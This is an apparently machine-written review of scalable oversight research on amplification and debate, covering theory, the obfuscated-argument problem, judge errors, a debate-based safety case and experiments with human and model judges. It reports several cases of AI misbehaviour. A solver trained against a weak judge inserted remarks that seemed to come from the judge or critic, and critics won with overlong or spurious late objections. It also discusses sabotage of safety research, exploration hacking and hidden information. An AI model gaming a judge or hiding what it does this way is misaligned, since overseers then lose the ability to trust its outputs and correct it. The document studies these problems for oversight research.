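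Critics have also compared amplification to an enormous bureaucracy in which each official sees one file and nobody understands the whole case. Christiano and colleagues argue that a team of copies would have fewer problems than a human organisation, because the copies have no careers or rival interests. Unlike the models in a debate, they also have no side to defend. This is a good answer to worries about competing interests, but an honest assistant can still pass on a convincing mistake, and someone who sees only the assistant's answer may have no reason to doubt it.

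Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) provide recent evidence about that last problem in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They had Google's Gemini model split up questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Gemini filled in the parts it was confident about, and people could edit those and answer the rest. With this help, the majority answer among three people was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people without help. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, which matter most for oversight, people with help were right only 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% without it.

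The study didn't isolate the effect of splitting, and its comparison wasn't set up to establish cause and effect. On one of its eight datasets, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Even so, the result is a warning for amplification, which relies on the model to answer most of the parts. A person who would have spotted an error on its own may accept it when it is one of several reasonable-looking parts.

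Splitting may still be worthwhile if it makes a model's reasoning easier to check. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* compares having a language model reason through a question in one continuous text with having it answer subquestions separately, without seeing the rest. Answering separately made the stated reasoning reflect much more accurately how the model reached its conclusion, but kept only some of the accuracy gained by reasoning in one text. Developers may therefore have to give up some performance for better oversight.

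### Splitting without the training loop

Ought's later work still split up questions but no longer trained the model. *Recursive amplification*, part of a programming tutorial, shows a short program that asks a language model for subquestions, has it answer them, and adds the answers to the original prompt. The user sets how many layers to run. The program doesn't change the model, so the model is no better at the next question. In the tutorial, Ought aimed to have people supervise a system's reasoning steps instead of only its final results.

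The experiments with people never produced a clear result. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, found the results inconclusive, asked whether there would be any more, and couldn't find a later update.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite amplification, mostly for the idea of splitting up hard questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits Christiano and colleagues and Wu and colleagues for its approach, which breaks a complex request into a tree of small decisions. Users who couldn't write a full specification choose or rank options at each point. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a method for tasks that are hard to split. It relies on specialists who can't identify the right answer but can rule out wrong ones in their own field. *Human-LLM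 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions amplification as a way to produce training signals, but addresses a different situation, in which a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. It isn't clear from these papers whether any AI company still trains models with the full loop.

Splitting itself has become common in AI agents. The software that runs a model through a long task, called an agent scaffold, may hand parts of the task to other copies of the model, called sub-agents. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes systems whose designers fix the subtasks in advance from those where the model helps choose them. For example, some software-writing systems follow a fixed sequence of design, coding and testing.

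A team of sub-agents looks a lot like Amplify^H(X) with the human removed. The resemblance is closest when a person chooses the subtasks and decides how to combine the results. If the model stays the same afterwards, this is only one step of amplification, without iteration. A developer could add iteration by training the next model to reproduce the team's finished work. But if the developer kept only work that passed an automatic test, good work would just mean work that passed. That would be closer to AlphaZero, and it would work only for tasks that have such a test.

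## When an honest arguer should win a debate

In amplification, the person who combines the answers may accept a convincing mistake because none of the model's copies has a reason to expose it. Debate adds an opponent that earns its reward by exposing mistakes. Irving and colleagues set out the game in 2018:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
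3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true, useful information.
4. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains by winning, the other loses.

The models improve by playing against each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, a developer can use the answer from step 1 without holding a debate. The rules don't force either model to lie, and both may give the same answer. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign one model to defend a false answer to see whether the honest one wins.

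Debate rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a model trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues thought researchers would have to test the claim separately in each setting.

### Narrowing the Syme question to one line

Suppose the judge can't read the story about Syme but can look up any single line that a debater cites. One model answers (B), that he expected a reward. The other answers (D), that he had no plans and leapt at an adventure. The debate could go like this:

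1. The model defending (B) cites a line, shortly before Syme accepts, in which he thinks about what he could gain.
2. The model defending (D) can't deny that the line exists, so it claims that Syme gives up on the reward before he accepts.
3. The model defending (B) replies that he never gives it up, and challenges its opponent to cite the line where he does.
4. The opponent cites the most promising line it can find, and the judge reads it.

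The judge started with a question about the whole story and now has to decide only whether Syme gives up on the reward in this one line. The lie in step 2 was easy to tell, but it committed the model to a line the story doesn't contain. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes real debates over QuALITY stories, where debaters quoted the text to judges who hadn't read it.

The full reason for an answer includes every argument, counterargument and reply, but a debate follows only one path through them. Irving and colleagues argue that one path can be enough if both sides choose their strongest moves, just as a novice can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching a single game and counting the score. A model loses if it switches to a different argument, a rule meant to keep the debate on one path.

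The judge also has to hear the whole debate before deciding. In an example from the 2018 paper, two models are asked where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before hearing that reply would have wrongly chosen Alaska.

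This format works poorly for conclusions that rest on many weak clues. If a dozen weak clues suggest that Syme wanted the reward, an opponent can pick any one of them and truthfully call it weak. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. They acknowledge that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

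### What a limited judge can decide

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the solution to a sudoku. A judge who can check solutions can supervise a single model that finds them. The same judge can in theory settle much harder questions by having two models argue against each other, including some questions for which any complete solution would be too long to check.

The exact result replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H receives the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs "yes" or "no". In the table, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every statement y".

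| What the judge receives | When the answer is "yes" | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One argument | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An argument and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate of polynomial length | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time judge can check. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer after a debate with polynomially many statements, provided both debaters play optimally.

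Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose a debater claims 78,499. It must also say how many are below 500,000. If it gives the correct figure, 41,538, its claim leaves 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. The opponent disputes that half, the debater has to split it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract, and check that number.

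Optimal play leads the debate to the right number. At every split, the opponent has to know which half contains the lie, because if it disputes a range that the debater counted correctly, the lie goes undetected. The theorem assumes that neither side ever misses its best move, which may take unlimited computing power.

The judge's last check must also be correct. Suppose a judge correctly classifies every number up to 100 as prime or not, except 91, which it thinks is prime (it is 7 × 13). There are 25 primes in that range, but a dishonest debater claims 26 and miscounts only in ranges that contain 91. An opponent that keeps disputing the false count ends up at 91, where the judge always sides with the dishonest debater.

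Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and didn't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hoped the theorem meant that, once judges were good enough, only the models' abilities would limit what debate could do. They didn't know whether people are good enough judges for this.

### Debating handwritten digits

"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels.

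| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change its answer | Honest wins if the liar must commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column reports a demanding test, because an image counted as a win only if the honest debater beat all nine possible wrong answers. Making the liar commit to an answer helped far more than two extra pixels did. In the Syme debate, the equivalent would be stopping the model that defends (D) from switching to (C) once its evidence looks weak.

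Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The debaters were a search program rather than trained models. The program simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge without limit. The experiment therefore tested debate under strong play, and left open whether training would lead to such play. It also had no version in which a single debater chose all the pixels, so it couldn't show that the results depended on having an opponent.

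*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 rerun with three image collections, compared debate with consultancy, a baseline in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had learned only from random cells, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant got better at searching for persuasive cells. The drop was between 3.1% and 22.8%, depending on the images. Debate's accuracy stayed about the same, but it was never more than 2.9% better than combining the judge's own guesses over random sets of cells.

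The researchers then trained the judge on the games themselves, so it could learn how the debaters chose their evidence. After this training, consultancy did about as well as debate. On MNIST, a judge that saw only the revealed cells reached 95.8% accuracy with consultancy and at most 92.3% with debate. In this setting, the opponent seems to have been useful mainly for protecting a judge that was easy to fool. This differs from the benefit described by the theorem, in which a second debater extends what even a faultless judge can decide. Images of digits may be too easy to show that larger effect.

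### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found several tricks that helped dishonest debaters, such as using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it meant, and changed the rules to prevent these tricks. They had no fix for the obfuscated argument problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They thought this problem might limit amplification as well.

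A standard example starts with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing what divides it. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. The opponent knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which one. To find out, they would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a practical amount of time for large enough numbers.

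The opponent can only guess which range contains the divisor. If it guesses correctly, the debater divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the opponent has to guess again. After six rounds, the opponent has a one in a million chance of having found the divisor.

In this example, the judge could run the quick test too. Long arguments about whether a drug is safe or a large program has a security hole usually have no such test. The honest opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

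The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, which would let the opponent factor the number. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped that assumption in their work on doubly-efficient debate. They designed games that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The judge still reads only a little of the argument, but the debaters can no longer go into detail only where they disagree, which was the main convenience of the original game.

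### Letting the challenger be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that convenience but changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. The process repeats until the last round, when the estimate is checked against a human judgment. The prover earns a reward only when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward depends on the size of the error.

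In the example with the ten ranges, the estimator can assign each range a 90% chance of containing no divisor and still be certain that one of them contains one. The prover doesn't know which range that is either, so it will probably pick one of the nine true claims, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

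An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing when each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If the ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change. Since 1 = 4 × 1/4, this argument has ρ = 4. A proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, has ρ = 1,000, because an error in any step invalidates it.

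For a debate with d rounds, the main theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover that can answer all of its own smaller claims, and has a stable way of splitting the question, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average reward down to (the prover's chance of being right)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η can be as small as the developer likes.

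A prover that always lies therefore earns at most η. The estimator has to do more computation than the prover, and the extra computation rises steeply with the number of claims per round. It includes a factor of 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so the number of claims per round has to be small. The advantage is that training needs fewer debates. With ten claims per round and six rounds, an opponent that guesses would catch the flaw about once in a million debates. If ρ is 4, the number of debates needed for a useful signal scales as 4⁶, or about 4,000.

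The game rejects an unstable argument even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. It protects the judge from false arguments, but both models could have the right answer and still have no way to get it accepted. The researchers suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims and saving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A dozen faint hints about Syme might then be an advantage, as long as the conclusion would still hold if a few of them were wrong.

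An earlier version of the paper defined the stability condition differently, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem concerns average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate.

### How much a judge must read

Even a debate with the right incentives would be of little use if the judge had to read all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and the debate, to reach the right verdict.

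The main technique is cross-examination. One debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other gives the position of a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads that position, then the step's claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The judge can't read much less than that. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge has to read at least about log₂(n) bits.

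The researchers also prove that, for a question n bits long, a judge who reads only on the order of log(n) bits can decide every problem in PSPACE. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, in which the judge also gets extra instructions that depend only on the question's length.) For a question a million bits long, they estimate that the judge would read about 20 bits.

This is encouraging about how much human time debate would need, but 20 bits are not equivalent to 20 human judgments. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who knows the structure of the whole computation. A person would also have to understand the disputed step. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge had never studied. Even if the debaters narrowed their disagreement to a single inference, the judge might not know what most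 of its words meant.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts human judgments directly, and aims for debates that solve broad classes of problems with few judgments. Like most of this theory, it represents the person as an oracle, a box that answers any question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that such analyses define correctness by the oracle's answers.

### When the judge is reliably wrong

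People make mistakes, and some of them are predictable. The 2018 paper raised concerns about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges make errors in statistical reasoning, and that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. After training models with debate, Kenton and colleagues concluded that, with current models and rules, the models will learn to exploit the judge's errors unless developers restrict the debaters.

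Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a partial remedy. Suppose people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The opponent may then overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. The debater making the claim can win only if its argument still holds after these changes, so the argument can't depend on a few answers that might be mistaken.

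Irving pointed out a serious problem with relying on a judge's usual error rate. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer them towards very strange questions, where they might be wrong most of the time. For example, a judge whose only mistake about the numbers up to 100 is thinking that 91 is prime has an error rate of 1% over those numbers, but would be wrong in every debate that a liar steers to 91.

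A reader asked how anyone could measure ε on questions that have no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise ε until the method starts to fail at useful work, then lower it slightly. The second would give developers a workable setting, but no evidence that people's real error rate is below it. Another reader worried that an opponent could always use its allowance on the few answers that matter to the question, so that even true claims would lose.

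Voudouris, Witte and Akata returned to the problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) as showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and his co-authors argue that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just accurate on average. They suggest that juries could reduce the risk if their members have different weaknesses. A jury of 100 people who all believe that 91 is prime would judge that claim no better than one of them. Carro and colleagues saw something similar in panels of copies of one AI model. When most copies started with the same false belief, a majority vote preserved it, and adding more copies didn't help.

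### What a safety case would need besides debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. Buhl and her co-authors consider an AI agent that does safety research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument that it won't has four parts, each of which needs something that the debate game doesn't provide.

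| Claim in the safety case | What it needs besides the game |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | Training leads to strong play, and the models try out the winning arguments instead of avoiding them |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Human judgments are good enough, and obfuscated arguments don't win |
| The agent stays honest while the company uses it | The company keeps training it on new work |
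| The company can tolerate a few errors | The work is low-stakes, its computer systems are secure, and the agent isn't extremely superhuman |

The theorems bear mainly on the second claim. They describe what happens when both models play well, but don't show that training will make them do so. A model might deliberately avoid certain arguments during training so that they are never rewarded or corrected, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Can we trust the judge*, a 2025 proposal for testing debate, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding one debater fixed while training the other to find flaws that a human judge might miss in the fixed debater's answers. This would help with arguments that the fixed debater already uses, but less with any that it has learned to hold back.

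Debaters might also hide information in the way they split up a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among the problems their method doesn't solve, and say that the safety case has many other gaps.

The argument depends heavily on the low-stakes condition. According to the post introducing the safety case, if a small number of mistakes are acceptable, the company can correct the agent through further training as mistakes are found. A guarantee about average rewards may then be good enough, because one false result among thousands of experiments does limited damage. The same guarantee would be far less reassuring for an agent that could cause a disaster with a single action.

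## Debate in experiments with human and model judges

A safety case built on debate depends on judges reaching better verdicts with a debate than without one, and the theorems can't show whether real judges do. In 2022, researchers based mostly at New York University ran two experiments in which people judged arguments written by other people, and neither experiment showed a benefit.

### Arguments that did not help readers

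For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue about QuALITY questions. Each writer defended either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one in up to 500 characters, and picked one to three short passages from the story as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. They could open the story on every question. On some questions they also saw the passages both writers had picked, and on others they saw both the passages and the arguments. On the rest they had only the story.

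The passages made the workers more accurate, but the arguments did not. About a quarter of the workers in a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, though this made no difference to how well they did.

The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because their writers did not respond to each other. Someone arguing that Syme had no plans and leapt at an adventure (D) did not have to address the evidence that he expected a reward (B). In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, which much the same group published later in 2022, a second set of writers wrote counter-arguments to the original arguments. The judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. They got 74.8% of the questions right with the story and the passages, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments.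 Differences this small could be due to chance. Reviewers gave a sample of the arguments an average quality score above 7 out of 10, so bad writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help.

In both experiments, though, the judges could work without the debaters' help. A judge unsure about Syme could search the text for any mention of money, and time spent on the arguments left less time for reading the story.

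### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and colleagues let debaters read a whole story, while the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the lines they quoted. Software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge could rely on those even when nothing else seemed trustworthy. Most of the 19 participants were experienced competitive debaters.

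Judges chose when to stop and gave a probability for each answer. Their score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer 50% would score −1. After two extra rounds, a judge would score about −0.25 for giving the correct answer 90% and about −3.4 for giving the wrong answer 90%.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the correct answer in half of the sessions and for a wrong answer in the other half. The judge doesn't know which. A consultant can write and quote twice as much per round as one debater, so consultancy and debate allow the same total amount of text. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person also judges a model that nobody contradicts.

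| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With people arguing, debate had a ten-point advantage, which chance alone would produce about one time in 25. With GPT-4 it had none.

GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. They were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the correct answer. GPT-4 also debated poorly. Its debates contained about a third as much newly quoted text per round as the human debates, and it often repeated quotations.

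Human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two human debaters did together, and their sessions were longer, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain why debate did better than consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If a consultant were defending (D), the line in which Syme thinks about a reward might never come up unless the judge happened to ask about money, whereas an opposing debater would quote it at the first opportunity.

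In 46% of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Better debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these mistakes.

Human debate was the only set-up in which judges scored better on average than they would have by stopping immediately at 50%. It averaged −0.89 under the scoring rule, while the other three set-ups averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. Judges in those three were usually right, but they lost points for extra rounds and were penalised heavily when they were confidently wrong.

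This is moderate evidence at best, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the story, and found a clear benefit with model debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a second model, standing in for the judge, selected the most persuasive one.

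| Judge | Accuracy with the question only | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges did about as well with these consultants as they had with GPT-4 in the previous experiment, but ten points better with the debaters. So the new benefit probably came from better debating rather than a weaker baseline, although the judges and questions were different. Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds.

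If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, stronger debaters should lead to more accurate verdicts. To test this, Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying strength and gave them ratings like those of chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. Each debater also received separate ratings for defending correct and wrong answers. Debaters generally did better with the correct answer, and this advantage was largest for the strongest debaters. When strong debaters argued against copies of themselves, judges were more accurate. With consultants, however, selecting the most persuasive arguments helped the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, so judges became less accurate.

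This supports the central claim of debate, but only when the judge can verify quotations. Without verification, the model defending (D) could invent a scene in which Syme gives up on the reward, and the judge could not tell it was false. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to debates with verified evidence. Choosing the best of 16 arguments also reveals only tricks that the model would sometimes have used anyway, while training can teach it new ones.

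### Judges who can see the whole task

A debate about a hidden story may help simply because it shows the judge parts of the story. But someone reviewing a large program usually has all the code already and still can't tell whether it works. A 2024 study of model judges, also led by Kenton, had found smaller and less consistent benefits on tasks with no hidden text.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic, the same model with different instructions, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model, which could see the whole task, the answer and everything the two had written, judged whether the answer was correct.

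No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, either in debate or in the baseline, open consultancy, where the consultant chooses an answer and argues for it. Open consultancy is usually harder to beat than ordinary consultancy. A judge who always believes the consultant gets half the answers right in ordinary consultancy, but in open consultancy is right as often as the consultant, which was about 74% of the time for the strongest programming model.

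Accuracy would flatter such a judge, so the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and then averaged the two results. If 74 out of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 74%. Its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", because it never rejects anything, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

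| Task | Debater / judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1, debate over open consultancy | Correct verdicts the judge had checked itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |
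| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs by 7 to 16 points. The 7-point gain comes from rerunning the first pair with a simpler judge prompt, which halved that pair's gain. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rejecting wrong answers is especially useful in training, where approving one teaches the model to repeat it.

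Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps if the critic can tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and if the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked fewer answers themselves after the critic had spoken, and often just summarised what the critic had written. Neither condition held in either pair, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

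The models in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, which is often given as the reason to expect critics to be useful. Two of the pairs still gained nothing, so this advantage does not explain why only some pairs gained.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. When the researchers kept only the answer and the first critique, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique takes much less work than a full debate, but it is also further from the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

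Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers drew the two conditions from the same data that the conditions explain. In June 2026, after adding mathematics problems to their blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they instead described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That ability can't simply be the ability to solve the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and still benefited from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved half of its programming problems and did not benefit.

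### Training debaters to win

In all of these experiments, the debaters were people or models that researchers had prompted to argue. The original proposal was to train models on debates, which could make them more honest or better at fooling the judge.

An early debate experiment by Ansh Radhakrishnan in 2023 produced no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a gain of about four points after training models by having them debate themselves. Both experiments used QuALITY questions, assigned the debaters their sides, and measured the judge's accuracy. A developer would also want to know whether the trained model gives better answers.

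Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by adding a critic to the RLAIF set-up in which their mathematics model had learned to exploit a weaker judge. They trained one model as both solver and critic. The judge stayed the same throughout and could see the whole problem. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Neither reward used the correct answers.

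With debate, the solver got at most 74.7% of the held-out problems right. Its peak without a critic was 72.6%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers warn that it is less certain than their statistics suggest because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy and the reliability of the judge's verdicts both declined after the peak, as the solver learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's performance was stable for much longer. This stability could matter more than the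 higher peak to a developer who lacks the correct answers needed to detect a decline.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This alone could have delayed reward hacking. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and did not drop afterwards, so slow learning is probably not the whole explanation.

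The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer responses. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions had no lasting effect. It often conceded at first but rarely did by the end, because its reward depended entirely on the judge rejecting the solution.

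Wells, Velja and co-authors ran a similar experiment in 2026, also with mathematics problems and a weaker judge. Their solver became more accurate too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic would first call a solution correct, then attack it in the critic's last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

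Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's problems were easy for its model, so the model's reasoning had to be kept short to leave room for improvement. That may explain part of the difference, but the two experiments' results are more similar than their headline findings suggest. In both, the solver improved, and a critic that wasn't restricted enough exploited the judge. A critic limited to 150 words has less opportunity to do this.

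It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment approximated training in 2026 by sampling 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge liked made them less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought almost no further improvement. By contrast, in early tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that weren't trained alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. Selecting from 50 solutions optimises the solver much less than a long training run would, so Arcadia's solver may not have had the chance to learn to beat a fixed critic. Arcadia's main analysis also covered only 28 questions.

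### People who start with a false belief

Judges in the QuALITY experiments had no prior opinion about the story, but people who oversee AI systems will often have opinions, some of them wrong. Carro and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

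The researchers gathered 507 human judgments across five conditions. About half of the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. All participants first chose between two specific claims. Depending on the condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy as a consultant, and chose again. The researchers assigned the sides, and there was no hidden text.

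Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is biased somewhat towards debate, because the debate group began with more mistakes to correct. With about a hundred people per condition, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance. A separate group that read debates before discussing them went from 52.0% to 63.0%. This suggests that the low starting point doesn't explain all of the improvement after debate, although this group's gain was not statistically significant by itself.

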